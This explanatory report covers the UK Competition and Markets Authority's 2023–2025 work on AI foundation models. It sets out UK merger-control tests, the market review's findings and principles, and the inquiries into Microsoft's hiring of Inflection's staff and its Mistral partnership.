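# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's reviews of AI foundation models and partnerships

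## The CMA's powers and the legal tests for a merger

Between 2023 and 2025 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), studied the market for AI foundation models and examined deals between large technology firms and the companies that develop these models. It concluded that Microsoft's hiring of almost all the staff of the start-up Inflection was a merger, and cleared it. It also concluded that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or the separate partnerships that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had with Anthropic.

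The CMA decided those partnership cases by asking whether the deals counted as mergers under UK law, and it never reached a view on whether they harmed competition. The legal tests therefore matter more here than in most merger inquiries.

Parliament created the CMA in 2013 to enforce competition law, review mergers and protect consumers across the economy. The CMA's *Mergers* (2025), guidance for companies and their lawyers, gives the fullest account of its merger powers. Ministers can intervene in a merger inquiry only on a few public interest grounds, such as media plurality or the stability of the financial system.

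The CMA's work on AI consisted of a market review and merger inquiries, which can have very different outcomes. Its study of foundation models was a market review, in which the CMA gathers information, publishes its findings and makes recommendations but cannot order anybody to do anything. UK law also provides for a formal market investigation, which can end in binding orders, but the CMA did not open one into foundation models. A merger inquiry concerns a single deal, which the CMA can forbid, attach conditions to or, if the deal is already complete, reverse by making the buyer sell. Under the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the CMA can use these powers only on a "relevant merger situation", and a deal must meet three conditions to qualify as one.

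### Why AI developers depend on cloud firms

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on vast amounts of data, that people can adapt to many tasks. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product built on one. Training and running these models takes computing capacity, or compute, that ordinary processors cannot provide. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that closed the OpenAI case, developers need large numbers of specialised AI chips, networked in data centres so that they can share a single large computation.

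Cloud firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own data centres of this kind and rent them out. They also invest in developers. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2025, and Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic by March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Cloud firms can also offer developers' models to their own customers, as Amazon does with Anthropic's models through Bedrock, its foundation model service for businesses. The same company may therefore be a developer's investor, supplier and distributor, and also its competitor, since the cloud firms train models of their own. The CMA uses "partnership" to mean the set of agreements covering these arrangements.

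### The first condition: two enterprises cease to be distinct

Two enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or common control. Both "enterprise" and "control" have broader meanings here than in ordinary usage.

An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. It need not be a separate company, make a profit or have started trading. A group of employees and their know-how can be enough if they allow a particular business activity to continue. "Bare assets" are unlikely to be enough. Intellectual property on its own is also unlikely to count, unless the CMA can trace revenue directly to it. So a licence to use a developer's model would not normally amount to a merger by itself, but a licence together with the people who built the model might.

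Control has three levels. The highest is a controlling interest, which generally means more than half of the votes in a company. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's commercial policy without a majority of the votes. For instance, a shareholder with 40% of the votes could have de facto control if turnout at meetings was always below 80%, because that shareholder would then cast more than half of the votes at each meeting.

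The lowest level is material influence, which is the ability to materially influence a business's commercial policy. This policy includes strategy, budgets, major investments and the choice of senior managers. The acquirer need not have any say in the day-to-day running of the business, and the CMA does not have to show that the acquirer has ever used its influence.

Votes are the most familiar source of material influence. In a UK company, a holder of more than 25% of the votes can generally block a special resolution, the shareholder vote required for many important decisions. A smaller holding is unlikely to give its holder material influence unless other factors add to it, and the CMA has only rarely found such influence below 15%. The right to appoint a single director, or a single observer who attends board meetings, is seldom enough on its own. The usual protections for a minority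 investor, such as rights to information or to sell its shares, are not enough either.

Influence can also come from contracts, even when an investor has no votes. Amazon's investment in Anthropic, for instance, could convert only into non-voting shares. The CMA looks for agreements that make the target so dependent on the acquirer that the acquirer can sway its decisions. For example, the target may have to buy most of an important input from the acquirer and be unable to get it easily elsewhere, so the acquirer could threaten to cut off supply if it disliked the target's plans. Or a contract may require the target to get the acquirer's consent before it brings a product to market or works with a third party. An investor can also gain influence if a developer relies so heavily on its money that the investor's regular talks with the developer's managers carry unusual weight.

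The CMA applied this reasoning to AI in 2024, when it looked at Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral and identified agreements on compute and distribution as possible sources of material influence. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears challenges to the CMA's merger decisions, said in a 2013 case about Eurotunnel that economic dependence or a close relationship counts as material influence only if it gives the acquirer the ability to influence strategic commercial decisions. This test is central to assessing AI partnerships because a developer might rent nearly all its compute from one investor and still decide for itself what to build, what to charge and whom to sell to.

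An acquirer can also move up from one level to the next, and each move up can be a new merger. If company A gains material influence over company B, later gains de facto control, and later still buys a majority of the votes, the CMA could in principle review the relationship three times. A move down does not give the CMA a new case against A. The Microsoft and OpenAI case depended on the distinction between material influence and de facto control, which is hard to draw because, as the CMA accepts, no "bright line" divides the factors that point to one from those that point to the other.

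### The second condition: turnover or share of supply

The next condition concerns size. Under the rules the CMA applied in its 2024 decisions, which have since changed, a deal could meet this condition in either of two ways. The first was the turnover test, which a deal met if the target's UK turnover, generally its sales to UK customers, exceeded £70 million in its last financial year. Young AI companies can attract billions of dollars in investment while their UK turnover is well below that threshold.

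A deal meets the share of supply test if the merging businesses together supply or acquire at least 25% of some description of goods or services in the UK, or in a substantial part of it, and the deal increases that share, however slightly. The description need not match a market in the economic sense, and the CMA can measure the share by value, quantity, capacity, number of workers or some other criterion. When the drug company Roche bought Spark Therapeutics, which developed gene therapies, the CMA counted employees and, as an alternative, patents. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) used visits to chatbots' websites.

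Companies have complained that the CMA's broad discretion makes it hard to tell in advance whether it will claim jurisdiction over a deal. The Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld that discretion in 2021, in a case brought by the travel technology company Sabre, but ministers have since proposed to specify the factors the CMA should consider, according to JD Supra's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling the CMA’s Competition Regime*.

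The CMA's discretion is limited because the two businesses must overlap under some reasonable description of what they supply or acquire. If a cloud firm with no models of its own invests in a developer that sells no cloud services, and the two do not overlap in any other way, there are no shares to add together. The share of supply test is then not met, however large the cloud firm is.

### The third condition: four months

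If the companies have already completed a deal, the CMA has four months to refer it for an in-depth inquiry. That period starts at completion or, if later, when the material facts become public or reach the CMA. A press notice on the acquirer's website, together with coverage in the UK national or trade press, is normally enough to make the facts public. The CMA can extend the period in some circumstances, such as when a company fails to answer a formal request for information. It can also treat a series of transactions within two years as if they all took place on the date of the last one.

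The four-month limit is awkward for a technology that grows quickly. An investment may look too minor to investigate when the developer has no products on sale in the UK, and the four months will have run out long before the developer becomes important. This happened with Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019. The CMA believes that Microsoft gained material influence then, but the CMA can no longer act on it. Once the limit has passed, the CMA generally has to show that the acquirer has moved to a higher level of control.

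### An example with numbers

In an invented case under the 2024 thresholds, a cloud firm runs a chatbot that accounts for 22% of UK chatbot use. It buys a non-voting stake in a developer that has a UK turnover of £40 million and whose chatbot accounts for another 4%. The companies complete and announce the deal on 1 March.

The deal fails the turnover test because £40 million is less than £70 million. It meets the size and overlap requirements of the share of supply test, because the combined share of 26% (22% plus 4%) is over the 25% threshold and the deal would add four percentage points to the cloud firm's share. Only one of the two tests has to be met. If the developer's share were 2%, the total would be 24%, and the CMA would have to find another description of services for which the two firms' combined share reached 25%. To meet the time limit, the CMA must act by about the end of June.

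The first condition must still be met, and the 26% figure is no evidence that it is. It makes sense to add the two shares only if the cloud firm has some influence over the developer's policy. Otherwise they are still two competitors with 22% and 4%. The stake carries no votes, so the cloud firm cannot use it to block a resolution. The CMA would have to look for influence in the contracts and in how the two companies deal with each other in practice. It would have a good case if the developer got 90% of its compute from the cloud firm, could not replace it within a year, and needed the firm's consent before offering its models on a rival's cloud. If the developer instead rented from three suppliers and could shift its work among them freely, there would probably be no merger to review.

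All three conditions must hold, so the CMA can stop once it finds that one does not. It did this with Amazon and Anthropic, finding that their partnership met neither size test and leaving the question of influence undecided.

### Phase 1 and phase 2

A deal must meet all three conditions before the CMA decides whether it has led, or may be expected to lead, to a substantial lessening of competition in the UK. When the CMA finds that a deal is not a relevant merger situation, it has therefore not decided whether the deal substantially lessens competition. The CMA said this explicitly when it closed the OpenAI case.

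Companies have no general duty to notify the CMA of a merger before completing it. The CMA's mergers intelligence team looks for unnotified deals and picks out those with a reasonable chance of needing an in-depth inquiry. The Amazon and OpenAI investigations began this way.

The CMA normally has 40 working days to complete phase 1, the first investigation. The standard of proof is low. The CMA must refer the deal to phase 2 if it reasonably believes that there "is or may be" a relevant merger situation and a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, unless it accepts binding commitments from the companies instead. The same standard applies to influence, so in the invented case the CMA would not need to be certain that the cloud firm had influence over the developer to go further.

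In phase 2, at least three members of an independent panel reconsider the whole case, including whether the deal is a relevant merger situation. They have 24 weeks, extendable by up to eight, and must decide whether the merger more likely than not lessens competition substantially. Menon (2026) reported in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill* that the government announced a bill in May 2026 that would give the CMA's board a role in these decisions. None of the AI deals reached phase 2.

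### The thresholds since January 2025

On 1 January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the second condition. The new figures are in the current text of section 23 of the Enterprise Act, *Relevant merger situations*.

| Test | In the 2024 decisions | Since 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Target's UK turnover above £70 million | Target's UK turnover above £100 million |
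| Share of supply | At least 25% together, and the deal adds to the share | The same, and at least one of the businesses has UK turnover above £10 million |
| Large acquirer ("hybrid" test) | None | One business has at least 33% of some UK supply and UK turnover above £350 million; the other has a link to the UK |

The first two changes mean the CMA can no longer review some smaller deals. The third lets it review more deals, and matters more for AI because it requires no overlap between the two businesses and no increase in anybody's share. Parliament meant it for deals in which a powerful firm buys into a company that might later become a competitor, or that operates at another level of the supply chain. The company's link to the UK can be slight, such as an office or intellectual property rights there, or a service it offers to UK consumers.

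The new figures do not change the result for the invented deal. The developer's £40 million is still too little for the turnover test, and the combined 26% is still enough for the share of supply test, since £40 million is above the new £10 million minimum. Suppose instead that the cloud firm had no chatbot, supplied 40% of the UK's cloud computing, and had UK turnover of £2 billion. With no overlap between the two businesses, the deal would have failed both size tests in 2024. It would now meet the hybrid test, even if the developer's only UK presence were a London office. The CMA would still have to show that the non-voting stake and the accompanying contracts gave the cloud firm material influence.

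## What the CMA found in the foundation model market

The CMA launched its review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, after a government white paper had asked UK regulators to consider how to support the development and use of AI. It published its initial report on 18 September. The review covered the development of models, the products other firms build with them, and people's experience of those products. The CMA looked only at competition and consumer protection, and left safety, copyright and privacy to other regulators and the government.

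The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the short version of the report, draws on published research and on contact with more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others. The figure of about 160 models came from a Stanford University tracker, and not all of those models were in use or earning money. The CMA studied the market less than a year after ChatGPT launched, and on many points it concluded that it was too early to tell. The law firm Cooley observed in *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023) that the report did not identify any current competition concerns.

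### What it takes to build a model

Developers need data, skilled staff, compute and a lot of money, much of which goes on compute. Larger models trained on more data tended to perform better, but their cost rose faster than their size. The CMA cited compute estimates of $4 million for Meta's LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters (the adjustable values that store what a model has learned), and $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion. On those figures, a model about eight times as large cost 25 times as much.

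Most developers relied on cloud firms for compute. Specialised chips were scarce, and Nvidia was their main supplier. Cloud firms gave some start-ups credits to spend on compute, but the CMA heard a concern that larger companies were still "first in line" for big clusters of chips.

Data was less of an obstacle in 2023. Meta's Llama 2 and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion were pre-trained on publicly available data. The CMA worried that once developers had used up the free data, a company with its own store of user posts or articles would have an advantage, and others would have to buy licences. Developers could also train on the output of existing models, but it heard that this might permanently degrade the new ones. Seven months later, the CMA reported that no single source of data was a "must-have".

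One developer told the CMA that top engineers choose employers for their resources, so a firm short of chips may also struggle to hire. *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), from Open Loop, a policy programme run by Meta, also listed access to compute, data and skilled labour as a challenge.

Open models, which developers release for others to download and adapt, lower these barriers. After LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, an academic team adapted it into a new model, Alpaca, for $600. Another group, LMSYS, took three weeks to produce Vicuna, which it estimated at more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge and called the test "non-scientific". Both groups started from a model whose training Meta had already paid for, so their low costs are evidence that adapting a model is cheap but a poor guide to the cost of building one.

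### How the market could turn out well or badly

The CMA described a range of possible outcomes without predicting any of them. In the best, several independent developers compete to build the leading models, some open and some closed, and buy the inputs they need on fair commercial terms. In the worst, only a handful of firms can get those inputs, and they offer only closed models, charge unfair prices and have less reason to innovate.

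Competition in the market would depend on four uncertainties: whether privately held data became essential, whether models had to keep growing, whether early leaders kept their advantage, and whether open models stayed competitive. The evidence on early leads was mixed. A developer with many users can spread its training costs over them and learn from their feedback. But some developers said that a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends, so extra users do not directly improve it, and latecomers can learn from the leaders' mistakes.

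Competition between developers would not be enough if customers could not switch between them. Firms building products on these models told the CMA in 2023 that they could switch fairly easily, but the CMA was uncertain whether this would last. An assistant adapted over years to someone's writing, using their email and documents, is hard to replace with a rival that has none of that data. The CMA therefore wanted people to be able to take their data with them, and wanted models and the systems around them to work together.

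Foundation models could also weaken or strengthen the leading firms in existing markets. Chatbots might draw people away from Google's search engine, or Google might use its web index and its place as the default on many devices to build a better chatbot than its challengers.

### Harm to consumers

Models sometimes "hallucinate", producing convincing but false statements. The CMA heard that developers were unlikely to eliminate the problem. The limited research available suggested that people struggled to recognise AI-generated text and to tell whether it was true.

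The CMA also saw a risk that AI would make some existing frauds cheaper and more persuasive, including fake reviews and scam emails tailored to a particular victim. It was unsure whether people would use AI to write fake reviews, and noted that AI might also help firms detect them. It cited an experiment on deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. Participants spotted between 42% and 77% of the fakes, but reported confidence of 73% to 85% in their answers. The CMA warned that chatbots might one day include hidden paid promotion in their answers, though in 2023 it knew of no provider doing so. Hidden advertising is already illegal in the UK, whether a person or an AI writes it.

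When a chatbot misleads a customer, it can be unclear whether the fault lies with the developer of the model or with the "deployer", the business that built it into a product. If neither is held responsible, they have little reason to spend money preventing such mistakes.

### The principles

The CMA proposed seven principles in September 2023 and confirmed six in April 2024. The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* lists the original seven, and *CMA Publishes Update on its Initial Review into AI Foundation Models* (Mostyn, Jay and colleagues, 2024) sets out the final six.

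| Principle | What it asked of firms in September 2023 | What changed in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for the output that consumers receive | Firms at every level also help to keep the market competitive and act to protect consumers |
| Access | Do not restrict key inputs unnecessarily | Powerful partnerships and integrated firms should not reduce others' ability to compete |
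| Diversity | Sustain a range of business models, open and closed | Also covers the types of model and the ways of releasing them |
| Choice | Leave businesses enough options for using models | Extended to consumers |
| Flexibility | Let customers switch models or use several | Merged into choice |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling | Firms should not use partnerships or integration to insulate themselves from competition |
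| Transparency | Tell consumers and businesses about risks and limitations | Developers must give deployers the information they need, and deployers must make clear when a service uses a model |

Self-preferencing means that a company favours its own products over rivals' on a platform it controls. Tying and bundling mean selling products together so that customers who want one have to take another.

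Merging flexibility into choice changed little, since the CMA thought both served the same purpose. The new wording on partnerships matters more. In September 2023 the CMA had mentioned partnerships as something to monitor, and by April 2024 it had added them to the principles.

The CMA "urged" firms to follow the principles, but they are not legally binding, so a cloud firm that ignores the access principle does not break any law merely by doing so. Some of the conduct they cover is already unlawful. Competition law forbids a dominant firm from tying products in ways that harm competition, and consumer law forbids misleading customers. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can itself fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law. The access principle is that developers should be able to buy chips and data on fair terms, but existing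 law gives them no general right to do so.

### What changed in seven months

The CMA published an update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), on 11 April 2024 and the much longer *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) five days later. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a conference in Washington that the CMA had been "curious" when it started reviewing foundation models and now had "real concerns".

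Many of the developments the CMA reported look like healthy competition. The Stanford tracker listed more than 330 models, over 120 of them released since September. (Adding 120 to the earlier 160 gives only 280, so the tracker had probably also added older models.) Google and Anthropic had released models that they said beat GPT-4 on various tests. Developers were making small models that could run on a laptop, and Intel and AMD were bringing out chips to compete with Nvidia's.

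The CMA was concerned about who controlled the inputs to foundation models and the routes to customers. According to press reports, the wait for Nvidia's leading chip was up to a year. OpenAI had reportedly offered Google researchers pay packages worth $10 million. Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran the main cloud services on which developers trained their models, and now also ran popular online catalogues where businesses found and used them. Microsoft and Google were building models into office software and search engines that people already used. The evidence on switching had also become less reassuring. Most of the firms the CMA asked had never changed model provider, and some feared restrictive contracts or technical obstacles.

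### The count of over 90 partnerships

The CMA identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments since 2019 involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The other parties were developers, businesses that use models, and suppliers of data or software tools.

The CMA used public sources to map these relationships between firms. It included cash investments and any arrangement that one of the firms had described as a "partnership" or "collaboration". The arrangements differ greatly. For example, Microsoft supplies OpenAI with compute, Google gets data from the discussion site Reddit, and Amazon offers its cloud customers models developed by Cohere. The CMA left Apple's AI investments off the maps because it could not confirm that they concerned foundation models.

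The number of partnerships is good evidence that the same six firms appear throughout the industry, but poor evidence of control. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI and its $16 million investment in Mistral each count as one link. Public announcements seldom reveal the contract terms and the degree of dependence that determine whether an investor has material influence. The CMA noted that most of the partnerships did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more, but an investor can have material influence with a smaller stake.

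Overlapping links are also ambiguous. Anthropic had agreements with both Google and Amazon, which might leave it dependent on two powerful firms or might let it use each as leverage against the other. The CMA gave no comparable count for other investors or other young industries, so the figure of 90 is not enough to tell whether the network of links was unusually dense.

### The three risks

The CMA argues that the largest technology firms could have both the ability and the incentive to limit competition in AI. They control things that AI developers need, and AI threatens their existing businesses.

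**Restricting critical inputs.** Suppose a cloud firm also sells office software and trains its own models. A developer that rents the firm's chips plans an AI product that could replace the office software. The cloud firm could refuse to supply more chips, make the developer wait longer for them or raise its prices. The developer's next model would arrive late or perform worse, which would protect the firm's own models and its office software. The firm would lose rental income from the developer, so this would be profitable only if the business it protected was worth more than that income. The CMA had evidence that chips were scarce and that most developers relied on cloud firms for them, but it did not accuse any cloud firm of cutting off a rival.

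A firm that controls a phone's operating system, a search engine or a popular office package can steer customers towards its own AI assistant by installing it in advance or making it work better than competitors' assistants. Using the assistant produces data that may help to improve it, and customers become reluctant to switch. Microsoft had already put its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and Bing. The CMA accepted that this kind of integration can be convenient and efficient. This makes the harm difficult to identify, since people may stay with a built-in assistant because it is good or because leaving is hard.

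The CMA warned that large firms could use partnerships to reinforce their market power. A large firm can invest in a developer that might otherwise become a competitor, secure better access to its models than other businesses get, or gain a say in what it builds. The CMA said it would be more concerned if one partner already controlled an important input or a market where the models would be used, if the models were highly capable, or if one partner gained influence over the other's plans. It said some deals "may have been structured" to avoid merger control, and promised to examine more partnerships. Its inquiries into Microsoft's, Amazon's and Alphabet's partnerships followed from this concern.

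All of these risks would be greater in a market that tends towards one or two winners, for example because a service improves as more people use it. The CMA thought this possible for some AI products but did not say it had happened.

### The industry's reply

In *Oops AI did it again*, the law firm Linklaters argued against the CMA's change of tone. It said that so much new entry, from such a variety of firms, appeared to show competition "working very well", and noted that the CMA had itself found strong existing competition. Some companies and organisations that the CMA consulted but did not name also said that there was a good diversity of developers, which would probably continue.

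Developers also told the CMA that partnerships were an important source of money and compute. The CMA largely agreed, writing that such deals "may be an essential ingredient for the success of independent developers". On this view, banning partnerships would leave the large firms with fewer competitors, because a start-up without chips cannot train a leading model.

The argument about partnerships is stronger than the argument from the number of models, because hundreds of models can exist while only a few developers can afford to build the most capable ones. The CMA found that many of the best open models came from Meta, Google and other well-funded firms, though this did not mean those firms were harming anyone. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a regulator should wait for harm to appear, and less about the facts of 2024. Cardell based her answer on the CMA's experience of earlier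 digital markets, where a few platforms had become dominant. Other authorities shared the concern. According to JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024), the European Commission and the two US competition agencies joined the CMA in July 2024 in a statement that echoed its findings.

### What the CMA has done outside merger control

The CMA had promised a paper on AI chips and, as Mostyn and colleagues reported, a further update in autumn 2024. The review's web page, also titled *AI Foundation Models* (2023), lists neither. Its last entry is the April 2024 technical report, followed by a note that the CMA continues to monitor AI markets.

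On compute, the CMA pointed to its market investigation into cloud services, which began in October 2023 after a referral from the communications regulator, Ofcom. In its final decision on 31 July 2025, the inquiry group found that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft were by far the largest suppliers, and customers faced technical obstacles and charges when moving their data to another provider. The group ordered no changes but recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should have strategic market status in cloud services. That status, created by the 2024 Act, lets the CMA write binding conduct rules for a firm with entrenched power in a particular digital activity.

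The CMA has used the same power in search, where it is relevant to how customers' choices are steered. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews (the generated summaries above Google's search results) and AI Mode (which answers queries in conversation). It does not cover Google's separate Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a conduct rule that would let publishers keep their material out of Google's AI search features.

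## Hiring a team and buying a minority stake: Inflection and Anthropic

On 24 April 2024, thirteen days after setting out its concerns about partnerships, the CMA invited comments on two deals that Microsoft had announced in the previous two months. In one, Microsoft had hired nearly all of Inflection's staff without buying the company. In the other, it had made a small investment in Mistral and agreed to supply it with compute. The CMA also examined Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic. None of these deals was an ordinary takeover, so the CMA had to decide whether each was a merger it could review.

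### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own foundation models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot designed as a companion and promoted for its emotional intelligence, or "EQ". Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run its new consumer division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Almost all of their colleagues followed. The CMA's decision describes four agreements that accompanied the hiring. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, so Inflection could keep using the technology and licensing it to others. It also paid for a waiver of any legal claims by Inflection and its shareholders over the recruitment. It enlarged Inflection's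 line of credit and relaxed the conditions on it. Finally, it agreed to lend Inflection some of the engineers it had just hired, for a transitional period. The published decision omits the number of people hired and all the sums.

Microsoft said it had never wanted to buy Inflection outright, because it had already built Copilot and had no use for Inflection's chatbot, Pi, or for its users or brand. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned towards selling AI to businesses. It kept Pi running, but announced in August 2024 that it would limit free use.

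### The SeaFrance test

Microsoft and the CMA both relied on the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Société Coopérative de Production SeaFrance SA v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2015), which concerned a bankrupt ferry company. SeaFrance ran ships between Dover and Calais until November 2011. In January 2012 a French court ordered it to stop trading, and most of its employees lost their jobs. That July the Channel Tunnel's operator, Eurotunnel, bought the ships, the brand and nearly everything else, and a workers' cooperative agreed to provide the crews. The service resumed in August with three of the same ships, and 80% to 90% of its staff had worked for SeaFrance.

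The courts had to decide whether Eurotunnel had acquired SeaFrance's enterprise or had only bought some ships and hired sailors on the job market. The Court of Appeal took the second view, because the dismissals had ended the connection between SeaFrance and its crews. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, treating "economic continuity" as the deciding factor. Lord Sumption wrote that assets amount to an enterprise if they give the buyer more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring people separately, and if the extra comes from their having worked together in the old business.

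Eurotunnel met this test. The liquidator had kept the ships ready to sail, and SeaFrance's parent company paid €25,000 for each former employee who went back to work on them. Eurotunnel could therefore restart the service sooner, more cheaply and with less risk than if it had started from scratch.

The law exempts "bare assets" so that merger control does not hinder companies that grow by buying inputs, even inputs that once belonged to a competitor. Hiring is the most obvious example, and Microsoft based its case on it.

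### Bare assets or a business

Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. It said that each of them had resigned from Inflection and accepted an individual offer, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some of their colleagues had stayed or gone elsewhere. According to Microsoft, the licence was meant to protect the new employees from being sued for using what they knew, and Inflection still owned Pi and all its intellectual property and could do what it liked with them. Microsoft also said that Inflection's consumer and business activities were inseparable, and that this combined business had not continued at Microsoft, where the former Inflection staff worked on Copilot.

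The CMA replied that an enterprise can be part of a business's activities, and that the part developing AI for consumers had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft had obtained a team with existing projects, priorities and ways of working, which could start on Copilot immediately. Recruiting the same number of people from different employers would not have achieved this. The CMA gave little weight to the individual contracts because, in economic terms, the core of the team had moved together.

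The waiver is probably the best evidence for the CMA's view. Microsoft agreed the waiver with Inflection before making the job offers, which were conditional on it, and a company hiring on the open market does not normally pay the old employer and its shareholders for permission. The evidence of continuity is harder to assess because the CMA removed the key quotations from the published decision. It relied on papers prepared for Microsoft's board and on what Suleyman told Inflection's staff when he announced the deal.

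The decision's summary says that acquiring a team with relevant know-how, even without further assets, "may" be enough for a merger, but the full text says that Inflection's core team alone would have been enough. The licence only reinforced that conclusion, which did not depend on some computing clusters that Microsoft also acquired. The CMA reasoned that AI models go out of date so quickly that the intellectual property soon loses its value without people to develop it.

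This extends *SeaFrance*, where everyone accepted that Eurotunnel needed to have acquired both the ships and the crews. The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, had already said in its report on SeaFrance that key staff might constitute an enterprise in skilled service industries. The CMA did not say what proportion of a team has to move. A company that hired five researchers from a large laboratory would probably still be acquiring bare assets, but many cases could fall between that and Inflection. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, said that such reviews help to clarify which arrangements could fall under the merger rules, Computer Weekly reported. No court has ruled on the CMA's reasoning in this case, and Microsoft had little reason to challenge a decision that cleared its deal.

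### The 25% share

Inflection's UK turnover was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test. It measured shares by visits to chatbots' websites in February 2024, the month before the deal, using estimates from the web traffic firm SimilarWeb for 14 chatbots. It published the shares as ranges.

| Chatbot | Share of UK visits, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
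| Google's Gemini (formerly Bard) | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi together | 60–70% |

The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Without ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi had a combined share of at most 10%, far below the threshold. The decision gives no other description of goods or services on which the test was met. The CMA's power to review the Inflection deal therefore depended on its view of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which it was still investigating.

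Microsoft objected that the figures left out mobile apps and that it had picked the 14 chatbots on an ad hoc basis. Leaving out smaller chatbots could hardly have changed the result. If Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection had 60% of the visits to the listed chatbots, the missing ones would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 listed ones combined to bring that share down to 25%.

Microsoft's other, stronger objection was that employees have no share of chatbot visits, and that Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA answered that the team had supplied Pi before the deal and was now developing Copilot, so Pi's earlier visits were the best measure of what the team had brought to Microsoft. But Microsoft did not gain those visits, so the CMA was in effect using them to measure the team's past success. This was enough because the test requires only some increase in share.

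A similar deal today could meet the newer hybrid test through Microsoft's share of a product other than ChatGPT, perhaps office software. Pi's availability to UK consumers could provide the link to the UK.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA began phase 1 on 16 July 2024, days before the original four-month limit would have run out. It had until 20 September to decide because it had agreed an extension with the companies and the time limit was suspended for about a month when they failed to comply with formal requests for information. It cleared the deal on 4 September, after looking for harm in two global markets.

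Among the 14 consumer chatbots, Pi ranked tenth and was much smaller than the ninth. Its visits barely grew between January and April 2024, while those of many competitors rose substantially. Inflection's latest model performed about as well as many others on standard tests, so the company's main claim to be different was Pi's emotional intelligence. Most of the competitors the CMA asked could not judge how good Pi was at this, and there was no objective way to measure it. Several said that other chatbots had similar abilities. Microsoft's internal documents often discussed other competitors but seldom mentioned Inflection.

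Inflection's plans to supply models to businesses were at an early stage. It intended to use the model behind Pi, so its weaknesses in chatbots also made it a weaker competitor in this market. One potential customer said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities, and another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out. The CMA found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in either market.

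It is harder to know what Inflection might have become. The CMA could have found that the deal harmed innovation without showing that a future product would have succeeded. It concluded that Inflection was unlikely to have grown into a stronger competitor, but other companies had given it no evidence on this point, and it removed most of its account of Inflection's difficulties from the published decision. Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and managers as its main advantages. So the CMA regarded the team as substantial enough to be a business, but not as an important competitor. These findings are compatible because a business can change hands without customers losing much choice.

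The CMA considered only competition for customers, although the deal might also have affected competition between employers for AI researchers. That question has since come up in the United States. *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a group of senators asked the two federal competition agencies to look harder at "acquihires", deals in which a company takes on another's staff. As of July 2026, the latest entry on the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), was the full decision, published in October 2024.

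### Mistral and dependency

Mistral stayed in business under its own management, so the CMA had to ask whether Microsoft could influence it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) was its first decision on a partnership of this kind. Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. Mistral had agreed to use Microsoft's Azure cloud service for some of its compute and to offer its main commercial models there.

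The CMA said a supply or distribution agreement can give a cloud firm material influence by making the developer dependent on it. Signs include an exclusive contract that locks the developer in, or terms that restrict how the developer makes money from its technology. The cloud firm does not need to own shares in the developer, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*.

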